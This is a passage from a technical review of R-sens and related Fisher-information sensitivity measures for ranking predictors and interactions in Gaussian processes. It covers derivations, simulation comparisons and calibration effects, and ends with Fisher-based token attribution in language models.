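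Suppose there are ten observations of two uncorrelated predictors, each with an average square of 1, the estimated coefficients are 1 and exactly 0, and s is 0.5. At (0, 2), R-sens is 1.53 for x1 and 0.17 for x2. The score for x2 comes entirely from the spread part, which reflects uncertainty about its coefficient. With 1,000 observations and the same estimates, the scores are about 2.0 and 0.003.

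Giving x2 a positive score is defensible because an estimate of zero from ten observations does not establish that the true coefficient is zero, and because a forecaster should know that predictions become less reliable at extreme values of x2. But a user who reads the score as a measure of relevance would attribute influence to x2 only because there are few observations. Averaging absolute slopes over sampled models has the same drawback.

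Although the positive score is right for auditing a forecast, it is misleading for selecting variables. The spread part is still needed for selection, because some predictors affect the spread of the outcome. In the earlier example by Ewald and colleagues, the mean of the outcome is X2 and its spread depends on X1, so the spread part correctly shows that X1 is informative. R-sens alone cannot distinguish this case from a lack of data, but the analyst can, because the slope of the total variance is the sum of the slopes of its aleatoric and epistemic parts. Reporting these two slopes next to the mean part would show where a score comes from.

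### Binary outcomes and counts

A yes-or-no outcome has a Bernoulli distribution, whose only parameter is the probability π of a yes. Its Fisher information is 1/(π(1 − π)), so

R-sens(xi) = |∂π/∂xi| / √(π(1 − π)).

With more than two categories, as when a language model predicts the next word, the square of R-sens is the sum of (∂πk/∂xi)²/πk over the categories k.

In a logistic regression with unlimited data, the slope of the predicted probability π with respect to predictor i is βi·π(1 − π), where βi is the predictor's coefficient, and R-sens is |βi|·√(π(1 − π)). Since √(π(1 − π)) is the same for every predictor, R-sens ranks them by the absolute values of their coefficients. It also spreads importance more evenly across input values than the plain derivative, which is 5.3 times as large at π = 0.5 as at π = 0.95, compared with 2.3 times for R-sens.

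A Bernoulli distribution has no separate parameter for its spread, so epistemic uncertainty can enter only through π. In a Gaussian process classifier with a probit link, the model assigns each input a hidden score with posterior mean μ and variance τ², and

π = Φ(μ / √(1 + τ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Greater uncertainty pulls π towards one half. Suppose the hidden score has the mean and epistemic variance of the running example, so that μ = 2·x1 + x1·x2 and τ² = x2². At (0, 1), μ is 0, so π is one half however uncertain the score is. R-sens for x2 is then zero, compared with 0.71 in the regression version.

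At (1, 1), raising x2 raises both the mean score, which alone would give an R-sens of 0.23, and the uncertainty, which alone would give 0.35. Here the two effects act on the same parameter in opposite directions, so they partly cancel, and R-sens is only 0.12, compared with 0.69 for x1. A low R-sens in classification can therefore hide two substantial effects. This cancellation doesn't occur for normal predictions, where the squares of the effects add up.

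For counts, Paananen and colleagues use a Poisson distribution whose rate is the exponential of the hidden score. Averaging the rate over the posterior gives exp(μ + τ²/2). Call this average rate r. The Fisher information is 1/r, so

R-sens(xi) = √r · |∂μ/∂xi + ½·∂τ²/∂xi|.

In this formula, uncertainty no longer lowers the score. A larger τ² raises r and, with the same slopes, raises the score. This happens because the formula uses a single Poisson distribution with the average rate as an approximation. Averaging over an uncertain rate actually produces a mixture of Poisson distributions, which is wider. With μ = 3 and τ² = 1, the single Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of 5.8, but the mixture has one of 44. The approximation is accurate when τ² times the rate is small, which is not the situation R-sens was designed for. When uncertainty is large, a distribution with a separate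 parameter for its spread would be a better basis for the score.

### The Fisher metric on the inputs

R-sens changes one predictor at a time, but the same derivation works for a step in any direction. Let J be the matrix whose columns are the derivatives ∂λ/∂xi, and let

G = Jᵀ · I(λ) · J.

For a small step u, the KL divergence is about ½·uᵀGu. Geometers call G a pullback metric because it transfers a measure of distance from distributions to the inputs. Arvanitidis and colleagues prove that G equals the Fisher information computed directly with respect to the inputs. With α = 1, R-sens is the square root of a diagonal entry of G.

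In the running example at (1, 1), the diagonal entries are 4.5 and 1, and the off-diagonal entry is 3·1/2 = 1.5. Raising both predictors at the same rate changes the distribution at a rate of √(4.5 + 1 + 2·1.5) = 2.92. Raising x1 while lowering x2 changes it at a rate of √(4.5 + 1 − 2·1.5) = 1.58, because the two shifts of the mean partly cancel.

The effects of two predictors can cancel completely. If the mean is x1 + x2 and the variance is 1, all four entries of G are 1. Each predictor has an R-sens of 1, but raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictive distribution unchanged. Single-predictor scores do not reveal directions like this one, along which the prediction stays the same. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, explain that such directions are typical in neural network classifiers, because the inputs usually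 have far more dimensions than the outputs. With ten classes there are nine free probabilities, so at any image at most nine independent directions affect the prediction to first order, however many pixels there are.

### Computing R-sens from two predictions

An analyst can estimate R-sens without derivatives. Since the KL divergence for a small step h in xi is about ½·h² times the squared score, solving for the score gives

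R-sens(xi) ≈ √( 2·KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x + step h in xi)) ) / |h|.

*Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2017) proposed this method, called the KL method, before R-sens. It averages the quotient over the training points to get one score per predictor. The method requires only the predictive distributions at two inputs and a way to compute the divergence between them. If the variance is constant, the quotient approaches the absolute value of the mean's slope divided by the predictive standard deviation as h goes to zero.

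At (0, 1) in the running example, steps of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in x2 give scores of 0.56, 0.69 and 0.706, and the exact score is 0.707. Paananen, Piironen and colleagues used a step of 0.0001 for predictors with a standard deviation of 1. Steps up to a hundred times larger or smaller made no noticeable difference, but they warn that very small steps can be numerically unstable. The divergence shrinks with the square of the step, so at a step of 10⁻⁸ it is around 10⁻¹⁶, about the size of a computer's rounding error.

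Taking differences of the parameters λ and inserting them into the formula for R-sens is less sensitive to rounding error, because the parameters change in proportion to the step itself. *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration* (2026) computes its metric for normal outputs this way where it needs individual derivatives, because running the network twice took less time than automatic differentiation.

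The off-diagonal entries of G can also be computed from divergences. Each entry is the divergence for a step in both predictors minus the divergences for the two separate steps, all divided by h². When Arvanitidis and colleagues estimated these divergences by sampling, some of the resulting matrices had a negative determinant, which is impossible for the true G. The errors were largest at the edge of the data, where the predictive distribution changes quickly from concentrated to spread out. Exact derivatives, where available, are therefore preferable for analysts who want sensitivities mainly for uncertain inputs.

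Both versions of R-sens require an exact or approximate formula for the predictive distribution. For many models, the extra computation is small compared with fitting the model. In a Gaussian process with n training points, however, predicting a mean takes on the order of n operations and predicting a variance takes on the order of n². Scoring d predictors at all the training points then takes on the order of d·n³ operations, compared with d·n² for a score based only on the mean.

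### Interactions and R-sens2

The off-diagonal entries of G do not measure interactions. In the model with mean x1 + x2, the off-diagonal entry is 1 although the effects are simply additive. It shows only that the two predictors change the distribution in the same way. For interactions, Paananen and colleagues replace the first derivatives in R-sens with cross-derivatives:

R-sens2(xi, xj) = √( α · (∂²λ/∂xi∂xj)ᵀ · I(λ) · (∂²λ/∂xi∂xj) ).

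For normal predictions with α = 1, this is

R-sens2(xi, xj) = √( (∂²m/∂xi∂xj)²/v + (∂²v/∂xi∂xj)²/(2v²) ).

In the supplement to their paper, the variance term has two derivatives with respect to the same predictor, which appears to be a misprint. In the running example, the cross-derivative of the mean is 1 and that of the variance is 0, so R-sens2 is 1/√v. This is 0.71 at (1, 1) and (0, 1), and 0.32 at (1, 3).

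R-sens2 is not itself a derivative of the divergence, although Paananen and colleagues start from one. They differentiate the divergence four times, twice in each predictor. To see what this produces, write λ1 for ∂λ/∂x1, λ12 for the cross-derivative and so on, and let ⟨a, b⟩ stand for aᵀ·I(λ)·b. Near x, the KL divergence is about ½·⟨δ, δ⟩, where δ is the change in the parameters. Its fourth derivative at x is

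2⟨λ12, λ12⟩ + ⟨λ11, λ22⟩ + 2⟨λ1, λ122⟩ + 2⟨λ2, λ112⟩.

The exact derivative also has terms from the third and fourth derivatives of the divergence with respect to λ, which Paananen and colleagues set to zero. They then drop the factor 2 and the terms with third derivatives of λ, which leaves ⟨λ12, λ12⟩. Their derivation omits the term ⟨λ11, λ22⟩, which belongs in the full derivative.

Leaving this term out improves the measure. If the mean is x1² + x2² and the variance is 1, the predictors do not interact and R-sens2 is zero, but the full fourth derivative is 4 because ⟨λ11, λ22⟩ is the product of the two curvatures. This probably helps explain why, in a simulation by Paananen and colleagues, pairs that did not interact scored higher with the full derivative than with R-sens2. R-sens2 is thus justified by its resemblance to R-sens and by the fact that it ignores curvature in single predictors.

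The finite-difference method does not work for R-sens2. A cross-derivative requires a double difference, but the KL divergence reduces two distributions to one number. Computing the divergence after moving both predictors at once gives only the sensitivity in a diagonal direction. The analyst can instead take a double difference of each parameter in λ and insert the results into the formula.

### The choice of parameters

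One can describe the same normal distribution by its variance, its standard deviation or the logarithm of its variance. A measure of how the distribution changes should not depend on this choice, and R-sens does not. Its square is α·E[(∂ln p(y | x)/∂xi)²], which contains no parameters at all. For example, with the standard deviation σ as the parameter, the Fisher information is 1/σ² for the mean and 2/σ² for σ, and the formula for normal predictions becomes

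R-sens(xi) = √( (∂m/∂xi)² + 2·(∂σ/∂xi)² ) / σ.

Substituting v = σ² into the earlier formula gives the same result.

R-sens2 does depend on the choice. The following calculation is an addition to the paper by Paananen and colleagues. Suppose a single parameter λ is replaced by η = g(λ). The chain rule for first and second derivatives gives

∂η/∂xi = g′(λ) · ∂λ/∂xi,

∂²η/∂xi∂xj = g′(λ) · ∂²λ/∂xi∂xj + g″(λ) · ∂λ/∂xi · ∂λ/∂xj.

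The Fisher information for η is the Fisher information for λ divided by g′(λ)². This cancels the factor g′(λ) in the first derivative, so R-sens stays the same. The cross-derivative still has a term with g″, which vanishes only if g is linear or one of the two predictors does not affect the parameter.

Take a prediction with a constant mean and variance exp(x1 + x2). The table shows the scores for four descriptions of this one distribution.

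| Parameter for the spread | Cross-derivative | Fisher information | R-sens, x1 or x2 | R-sens2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance v | v | 1/(2v²) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation σ | σ/4 | 2/σ² | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Precision w = 1/v | w | 1/(2w²) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Logarithm of v | 0 | 1/2 | 0.71 | 0 |

The predictors x1 and x2 interact strongly if the analyst uses the variance, but not at all if the analyst uses its logarithm. Both results are correct, because effects that multiply on the variance add on its logarithm. Many neural networks return the logarithm of the variance, so the analyst may use it without noticing that the choice affects the result.

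The problem also affects the running example. With mean and variance as parameters, R-sens2 at (1, 1) is 0.71, and replacing the variance by its logarithm does not change this value because x1 does not affect the variance. But statisticians often describe a normal distribution by its natural parameters, m/v and −1/(2v). At (1, 1), the cross-derivative of m/v is 1/2 − 3·2/4 = −1, and that of −1/(2v) is 0. The Fisher information for m/v is v = 2, so R-sens2 is √2 = 1.41, twice its value with mean and variance as parameters.

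For binary outcomes, R-sens2 depends on whether the distribution's parameter is the probability or the log-odds. In a logistic model with the score x1 + x2, R-sens2 is zero if the parameter is the log-odds. If the parameter is the probability, as in the formulas of Paananen and colleagues, it is 0.20 at a score of 1. Plain cross-derivatives have the same ambiguity, as the earlier comparison of scores and probabilities showed, but there the analyst chooses which output to study. R-sens2 is supposed to describe the whole distribution, which is the same under either parameter.

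Differential geometry offers corrected second derivatives that do not depend on the choice of parameters, but several such corrections exist for probability distributions, so the analyst still has to choose one. With a single parameter, a reasonable choice is the scale on which the Fisher information is constant. This is the logarithm for a variance, as in the last row of the table, and the arcsine of √π for a probability π. Anyone who reports R-sens2 should at least state which parameters it uses and check whether the ranking of pairs changes when the variance is replaced by its logarithm.

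## Does including uncertainty improve the ranking of predictors?

R-sens takes more computation than the expected absolute derivative (EAD), which averages the absolute slope of the mean prediction and ignores uncertainty. In simulations by Paananen and colleagues, R-sens ranked predictors clearly better than EAD only when some predictor values were extreme, and mostly when the model's predictions were also wrong at those values. An earlier study by Paananen, Piironen and colleagues tested the KL method, which is R-sens computed with small finite steps, but compared it with a method other than EAD.

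### Length scales as a measure of relevance

That rival was automatic relevance determination (ARD), which reads the importance of predictors from the settings of a Gaussian process. The usual covariance function has a separate length scale li for each predictor:

k(x, x′) = σf² · exp(−½ · Σi (xi − x′i)²/li²),

where σf sets the overall size of the function's variation. If li is very large, the function hardly changes with xi, so ARD uses 1/li as the predictor's relevance. The practice is still common. *Spectral Signatures of Spinning Dust from Grain Ensembles in Diverse Environments*, a 2026 astronomy paper, describes 1/li as a convenient and frequent measure of relative importance.

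Paananen, Piironen and colleagues give two reasons against using 1/li to measure a predictor's relevance. The first is that the data determine the ratio of σf to li much better than either value alone. Before any data arrive, the slope in xi has a standard deviation of σf/li. This is 1 whether σf and li are both 10 or both 100, and in both cases the function is nearly straight over the range of a standardised predictor. The two settings therefore give almost the same predictions, but the relevance is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

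The second reason is that ARD favours nonlinear effects. A function that bends several times within the data needs a short length scale, while a straight line fits well with a very long one, however steep it is. ARD therefore measures how nonlinear a predictor's effect is more than how much the predictor changes the prediction.

The study compared ARD with the KL method and with a second new method, VAR, which ignores predictive uncertainty. At each training point, VAR varies one predictor over its plausible values given the other predictors and computes the variance of the mean prediction. It then averages these variances over the training points. The average is the numerator of the total Sobol index, computed with a normal approximation to the predictor's conditional distribution. In the running example with independent standard normal predictors, VAR is 5 for x1 and 1 for x2.

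The first test used an outcome with eight equally important predictors:

y = Σj Aj·sin(φj·xj) + ε.

The frequencies φj ran from π/10, which gives an almost straight line over the data, to π, which gives a full wave. The factors Aj scaled every term to a variance of 1. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to 300 points and averaged the results over 200 random data sets. When the predictors were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, all three methods assigned higher relevance to the nonlinear predictors, but ARD gave half of the predictors a relevance close to zero. When the predictors were normally distributed, KL and VAR gave all eight almost equal relevance. Adding 42 irrelevant predictors did not change the pattern.

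The remaining bias of the KL method comes from using slopes. For the uniform predictors, the average absolute slope of the true function is about 1.7 for the straightest effect and 2.8 for the most curved one, although both account for the same variance. For the normal predictors, the values are much closer, at 2.5 and 3.0.

The second test used five public datasets with between 7 and 102 predictors. In each of 50 random splits, the researchers ranked the predictors with a full model, refitted the model with only the top-ranked ones, and measured how much probability density it gave to the test outcomes. KL and VAR both chose better predictors than ARD on all five datasets. The difference was largest for the first three or four predictors, and the new methods did no worse than ARD after that.

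The KL and VAR rankings also varied less between splits than ARD's. On the Boston housing data, both methods put the same predictor first in most splits, while ARD's first choice was divided almost evenly among three others. The researchers acknowledge that a projection method, which searches for a smaller model that reproduces the full model's predictions, could select even better predictors, but would need far more computation.

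These results are good evidence against ARD. They do not show that including uncertainty helps, because VAR also beat ARD. The study did not include a comparison with EAD, which would isolate the effect of uncertainty.

### Simulations with a known ranking

Paananen and colleagues made that comparison in their later work on R-sens. They simulated 200 observations of ten predictors, with an outcome equal to the sum of one effect per predictor plus noise. The effects had the same shape but differed in strength from 1 to 10, so there was one correct ranking.

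The researchers did not fit a model in this experiment. They used the true function as the mean prediction and gave it a normal predictive distribution whose variance grew with the square of the distance from the centre of the data. In a second version, they made the predictions wrong far from the centre by multiplying each effect by

1 + a·|xi|³,

where a is the absolute value of a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. They ran both versions for six shapes and four distributions of the predictors, with 500 repetitions each.

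The comparison included AED, which takes the absolute value of the average slope, and the average predictive comparison (APC) of Gelman and Pardoe. It also included four methods that do not use slopes: VAR, Shapley values (the basis of SHAP), partial dependence (PD) and permutation importance. Partial dependence measures how much the average prediction changes as one predictor varies. Permutation importance shuffles a predictor's values and measures the loss of accuracy.

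The table shows each method's ranking error minus that of R-sens for predictors with a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In each cell, the first number is for the true function and the second is for the biased one. A negative number means the method ranked the predictors better than R-sens did.

| Shape | EAD | AED | APC | Shapley | PD | Permutation | VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
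| x | 0.0 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 2.7 | 0.0 / 10.8 | 2.3 / 20.1 | 1.1 / 22.4 | 3.6 / 21.3 | 3.9 / 1.1 |
| x³ | 2.0 / 1.4 | 2.0 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 6.7 | 10.0 / 9.7 | 1.2 / 12.3 | 15.8 / 9.7 | 5.7 / −4.4 |
| x + cos(3x) | −0.1 / 2.6 | 4.0 / 6.7 | 5.9 / 14.0 | 1.7 / 23.4 | 1.8 / 25.1 | 2.8 / 24.8 | 3.0 / 4.0 |
| sin(3x) | 0.0 / 2.1 | 20.3 / 18.9 | 11.5 / 10.5 | 0.4 / 14.8 | 0.3 / 5.3 | 0.4 / 20.8 | 8.3 / 1.0 |
| x·exp(−x) | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.7 / 4.3 | 1.1 / 3.9 | −16.5 / 5.2 | 5.6 / 4.0 | −4.6 / −2.7 |
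| exp(−x²) | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.5 / 20.6 | 9.3 / 9.1 | 0.3 / 0.3 | −0.1 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The paper describes the error as an average over the predictors, but the numbers in the table appear to be totals over all ten. Some are well above 5, which is the average error per predictor when the ranking is completely reversed. As a total, the error is 2 when two neighbours in the ranking are swapped and averages 33 for a random ranking. The largest gap between EAD and R-sens, 2.6, is therefore little more than the error from one such swap. The gaps of 20 or more for AED on symmetric shapes are serious failures, which occur because positive and negative slopes cancel.

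The gap between EAD and R-sens comes from extreme observations. For a linear effect of strength 1 with a typical bias of a = 0.016, the model's slope at x = 10 is about 65 instead of 1. One such observation among 200 raises the average slope from 1 to about 1.3, which is enough to move a predictor past a slightly stronger one. R-sens divides the slopes at that observation by a large predictive standard deviation, so the observation counts for less. The shape exp(−x²) shows no gap because the effect and its slope both vanish far from the centre.

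The benefit must come from this discount. The simulated variance depends only on the distance from the centre, so the spread part of R-sens contains no information about which effects are stronger. The median absolute slope might work as well. It is also little affected by a few extreme rows and is simpler because it needs no predictive distribution, but the study did not test it.

### Where R-sens gained little or lost

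R-sens had almost no advantage over EAD when the predictors were less extreme. In their supplement, Paananen and colleagues repeat the experiment with independent normal predictors, with mixtures of two normal distributions, and with normal predictors that all have correlations of 0.8 with each other. The largest gaps between EAD and R-sens were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 respectively, and most gaps were zero. EAD was worse by a total of at least one place in only five of the 48 combinations of shape, distribution and model, and all five had heavy-tailed predictors.

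Other methods sometimes beat R-sens, most clearly for x·exp(−x) with heavy tails. There, the total ranking error of partial dependence was 16.5 places lower with the true function, and that of VAR was 4.6 lower with the true function and 2.7 lower with the biased one. Since an error cannot be negative, R-sens was wrong by at least 16.5 places with the true function, which is half the error of a random ranking. The slope of this function at x = −10 is about 240,000, so the R-sens ranking depends mostly on which predictor has the most extreme negative value. The discount is much too weak to prevent this because it grows only in proportion to the distance. VAR also beat R-sens by 4.4 places for the biased x³.

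The shortfalls were smaller with the mixtures of normal distributions. For the biased linear effects, partial dependence was better by 0.8, VAR by 0.7 and APC by 0.6. With correlated predictors, the corresponding advantage of partial dependence was 0.4.

Shapley values might have ranked the predictors better with a larger sample. The researchers kept the computation of all methods roughly equal, which left Shapley values with two predictions per observation and predictor. That is a very small sample for an average over many possible orders of the predictors.

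The design also favours R-sens because both the bias and the predictive variance grow with distance from the centre, so the simulated model is most uncertain where it is most biased. The experiment shows that the discount helps when a model's uncertainty follows its bias in this way, but not how often this is true of fitted models.

### Interactions

Paananen and colleagues tested R-sens2, the version for interactions, on fitted Gaussian processes. They mainly compared it with the expected absolute Hessian (EAH), which averages the absolute cross-derivative of the mean. One simulation had 12 predictors, eight main effects and three equally strong interactions, each the product of two predictors. Neither predictor in the first pair had a main effect, one did in the second pair, and both did in the third. The number of observations ranged from 50 to 300.

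EAH and R-sens2 gave nearly identical scores to the real interactions and correctly rated them as equal once there were enough data. Even with more observations, the H-statistic overrated the pair without main effects, and partial dependence overrated the pair in which both predictors had main effects.

With few observations, however, R-sens2 gave more weight than EAH to nonexistent interactions. The spread part of the formula probably explains this. Suppose the prediction is θ·x1·x2 plus noise of variance 1, and the posterior distribution of θ has mean 0 and variance 1. The cross-derivative of the mean is zero, so EAH is zero. The predictive variance is 1 + x1²·x2², whose cross-derivative at (1, 1) is 4, so R-sens2 is √(4²/(2·2²)) = 1.41. If θ were known to be 1, R-sens2 would be only 1. An interaction whose strength is very uncertain can therefore rank above a real one.

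The researchers also used two real datasets. The Concrete data relate the strength of concrete to its ingredients, with 103 observations and 7 predictors. The Bike data contain 1,339 hourly counts of bicycle rentals and 6 predictors. In each of 50 random splits, they used every method to rank the interactions in a full model, then refitted the model with only the top-ranked interactions.

On the Bike data, three interactions were enough to match the predictions of the model with all interactions. R-sens2 and EAH did equally well and chose better interactions on average than the other methods. On the Concrete data, even five interactions were not enough. The H-statistic was clearly worse than the other methods, which did not differ significantly from one another.

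The next table shows how much the rankings varied over 100 bootstrap samples, measured by entropy. Lower values mean more stable rankings.

| Method | Concrete | Bike |
|---|---|---|
| R-sens2 | 1.86 | 1.61 |
| EAH | 1.80 | 1.63 |
| AEH | 1.99 | 2.28 |
| Shapley | 1.90 | 2.58 |
| PD | 2.04 | 2.16 |
| H-statistic | 2.26 | 2.61 |

EAH was slightly more stable on one dataset and R-sens2 on the other. Paananen and colleagues conclude that their measures were at least as good as earlier derivative-based ones in every case they tested. That conclusion is too generous, given the false interactions in small samples. A fairer conclusion for real data is that including uncertainty made no visible difference to the ranking of interactions. The researchers did not make this comparison for single predictors, relying instead on the earlier Gaussian process study, which did not include EAD.

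### When the uncertainty is wrong

Paananen and colleagues recommend their measures only for well-calibrated models, warning that the measures can mislead if a model does not quantify its uncertainty properly. They did not test how much miscalibration matters, but a small example gives a rough sense of its effect.

Suppose predictor A has a true slope of 1 everywhere and predictor B a true slope of 0.8, so A should rank first. The model estimates both slopes correctly for the half of the cases near the centre of the data. For the other half, at the edge, it still estimates A's slope correctly but overestimates B's as 2. EAD is therefore 1 for A and 1.4 for B, so it wrongly ranks B first. The table shows the average R-sens for three models that make these mean predictions but have different predictive standard deviations (SDs), each constant within its region.

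| SD at the centre | SD at the edge | R-sens, A | R-sens, B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | B |
| 10 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.04 | B |

R-sens corrects the ranking only if the SD at the edge is more than five times the SD at the centre. If an overconfident model gives equal SDs in both places, R-sens wrongly ranks B above A, as EAD does. If the model is confident in the wrong region, the error is larger, and B scores almost twice as high as A.

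The ranking can change even when a model's SDs are all wrong by the same factor. If they are too large, the mean part of R-sens shrinks, but the spread part stays the same because it depends on relative changes in the variance. In the running example at (1, 1), x1 scores 2.12 and x2 scores 1.00 with the correct SDs. Once the SDs are more than about 2.8 times too large, x2 ranks first, because its score includes a spread part and x1's does not.

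Checking the average coverage of prediction intervals would not reveal every such problem. If 95% intervals cover 98% of outcomes in the central nine tenths of the data and 68% in the outer tenth, their overall coverage is exactly 95%. The discount matters most in the outer tenth, so coverage there needs a separate check on held-out data. With 100 test cases, the outer tenth contains only ten, so this check is difficult with small datasets, where Paananen and colleagues consider their measures most useful.

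### Independent evidence

Few independent researchers seem to have used R-sens since it was presented at a conference in 2021, and none appears to have tested its rankings. In the closest application, *Multi-output prediction of dose–response curves enables drug repositioning and biomarker discovery* extends the KL method to a Gaussian process that predicts how many cells survive at several drug concentrations. The extended method measures the divergence between two joint distributions over all the concentrations. This shows that the method is practical for several outcomes at once, but the paper does not compare it with a measure that ignores uncertainty.

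*Bayesian Optimization with Fisher Information Geometry* (2026) uses the R-sens formula for normal predictions, extended to all directions of change. It searches for inputs with the best outcome, so it provides no evidence about rankings of predictors.

In a study of battery ageing, Appiah and colleagues (2023) trained a Gaussian process on 20,000 runs of a battery simulator with 15 inputs. They scored each input twice, once using the squared slope of the predictive mean and once using that of the variance. Their model explained at least 98% of the variation in new runs, so discounting uncertain predictions would probably have changed little. Busk (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis Tutorial*, plots the two sets of scores in separate charts and repeats the warning that ARD overrates nonlinear predictors. This doesn't produce a single ranking, but a user can see whether a predictor scores highly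 because it changes the prediction or the uncertainty.

Support for Bayesian sensitivity maps is also indirect. *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) uses an ordinary network and a Bayesian version of it to estimate how much noise each pixel of a handwritten digit tolerates. The paper describes the Bayesian maps as easier to interpret, but this is a judgement about their appearance and does not show that they rank pixels more accurately.

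Another way to include uncertainty is to divide each slope by its standard deviation and square the result, as *Bayesian nonparametric models characterize instantaneous strategies in a competitive dynamic game* does with the slopes of a Gaussian process. This measures how clearly a slope differs from zero rather than how large it is. A slope of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.001 scores 100, while a slope of 3 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 9.

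*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) leaves the importance scores unchanged and estimates the probability that one predictor is more important than another by drawing 1,000 samples from the joint distribution of their Shapley values. The same idea works for slopes. In the running example at (1, 1), the slope in x1 is exactly 3 and the slope in x2 is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, so x1 has the steeper slope with probability 0.98. A lack of data then makes the order of the predictors less certain without raising or lowering the estimates of their effects, although the probability is only as reliable as the model's posterior distribution.

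## What do distribution-based sensitivities show in language models?

Researchers have recently applied the mathematics behind R-sens to language models. From the preceding tokens, which are words or parts of words, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities already form a predictive distribution that the analyst can differentiate.

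A language model's inputs differ from those of a regression. The model converts each token into an embedding, a vector with 1,024 entries in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, so a single score per token has to combine the derivatives with respect to all these entries. The embeddings of real tokens are also isolated points. A small step away from the embedding of "you" gives a vector that represents no token, so every edit a person can make is a finite change.

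The spread of a language model's distribution also has a different origin from the spread used in R-sens. R-sens uses a predictive distribution that averages over the posterior of the parameters, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) identifies this averaging as the step that captures epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary language model has one fixed set of parameters, so its spread is not epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. It can give two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each, as can the average of two models that disagree, but its spread does not come from disagreement between models.

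Measuring such disagreement requires several models. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) adds several small sets of trained weights to one base model and treats the resulting models as posterior samples. It then computes the epistemic part as the same difference of entropies used for image classifiers. This measure can still miss ignorance that all the models share. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. Such a model is perfectly calibrated despite lacking the information in the context. Several such models trained on plenty of text would agree almost completely.

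### The Fisher form for token scores

A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax. Suppose a small change in the input changes the score of token v by dv. The change in ln pv is then dv − d̄, where d̄ = Σv pv·dv is the average change in the scores, weighted by probability. The Fisher form is the average square of this quantity:

Σv pv · (dv − d̄)².

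This is the variance of the score changes under the model's probabilities, and half of it approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. Shifting all scores equally changes every dv and d̄ by the same amount, so the shift cancels.

The Fisher form therefore avoids the earlier objection to gradients of a single class score. In the two-class classifier built from the running example, the scores are m and 0. At (1, 1), the square root of the Fisher form is 0.64 for x1 and 0.21 for x2. Adding −3·x1 + 5·x2 to both scores, which earlier made x1 appear irrelevant to the first score, changes their derivatives with respect to x1 from (3, 0) to (0, −3). The variance of these derivatives stays the same, so the Fisher form still gives 0.64 and 0.21.

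To get from scores to embeddings, let y be the model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the scores. Let W be the matrix with one row per token for which the scores are W·y, and let Jt be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of input token t. Then

F = Wᵀ · (diag(p) − p·pᵀ) · W and Ft = Jtᵀ · F · Jt,

where Ft is the earlier pullback metric G for the embedding of a single token. The trace of Ft, the sum of its diagonal entries, is proportional to the average divergence over all directions of equally small change. It is also the sum of the squared R-sens scores of the embedding's entries, so it is a natural score for the whole token.

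### Three scores from one backward pass

Computing the trace exactly takes one backward pass for each entry of y. *Jacobian Scopes*, by Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, reduces this to a single pass. It chooses one direction v in the space of hidden states and scores token t by the length of vᵀJt, which is the fastest rate at which y can move along v when the token's embedding changes.

| Version | Direction v | What the score concerns |
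|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The row of W for a chosen token | The score of that token |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small move of y changes the distribution most | The whole distribution |
| Temperature Scope | y itself, scaled to length 1 | How sharply peaked the distribution is |

Semantic Scope is the length of an ordinary gradient, much like a saliency map for words. The objection to single scores applies to it.

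Fisher Scope is a shortcut to the trace. If F has eigenvalues λi and eigenvectors ui, then

trace(Ft) = Σi λi · ‖uiᵀJt‖²,

and Fisher Scope keeps only the term with the largest eigenvalue. This rank-one shortcut is exact when only two tokens have any real probability, because F then has a single direction, which corresponds to the difference between the two tokens' scores. In general, it discards a lot. On LLaMA-3.2 1B, the leading direction accounted for about 37% of the trace of F on average, and the first ten for about 65%.

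Discarding this part could in principle reverse a ranking. Suppose the eigenvalues are 4 and 3, token A moves y at rate 1 along only the first direction, and token B moves y at rate 2 along only the second. The trace is 4 for A and 12 for B, but Fisher Scope scores A at 1 and B at 0. Such cases seem uncommon, since using 256 directions instead of one only slightly improved the results of the removal test described below.

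Temperature Scope uses the length of y, written β, which multiplies all the scores. If the direction of y stays fixed, a larger β makes the distribution more peaked, and its entropy changes at the rate −β·V, where V is the variance of the scores divided by β. This rate is the same for every input token, so ranking tokens by their effect on β also ranks them by their effect on entropy. When the model forecasts numbers and its distribution is bell-shaped, the variance of the forecast is proportional to 1/β.

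The equivalence holds only while the direction of y is fixed, but changing a token usually changes that direction too. The length of y also has a limited range, because these models rescale the hidden state to a standard size and then multiply each entry by a learned constant. If all those constants were equal, β would never change and Temperature Scope would be zero for every token. It is therefore doubtful that the method works on ordinary text for the reason its name suggests.

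Temperature Scope is most clearly useful in forecasting. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues had LLaMA continue a series of two-digit numbers, a task in which the model spreads its prediction over about 20 plausible values. Semantic Scope explains only one of these values. Temperature Scope gave high scores to earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one when the series was chaotic, and gave more weight to recent values when it was a random walk. Both patterns are plausible, but nobody knows the correct attribution.

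### Removing the highest-ranked tokens

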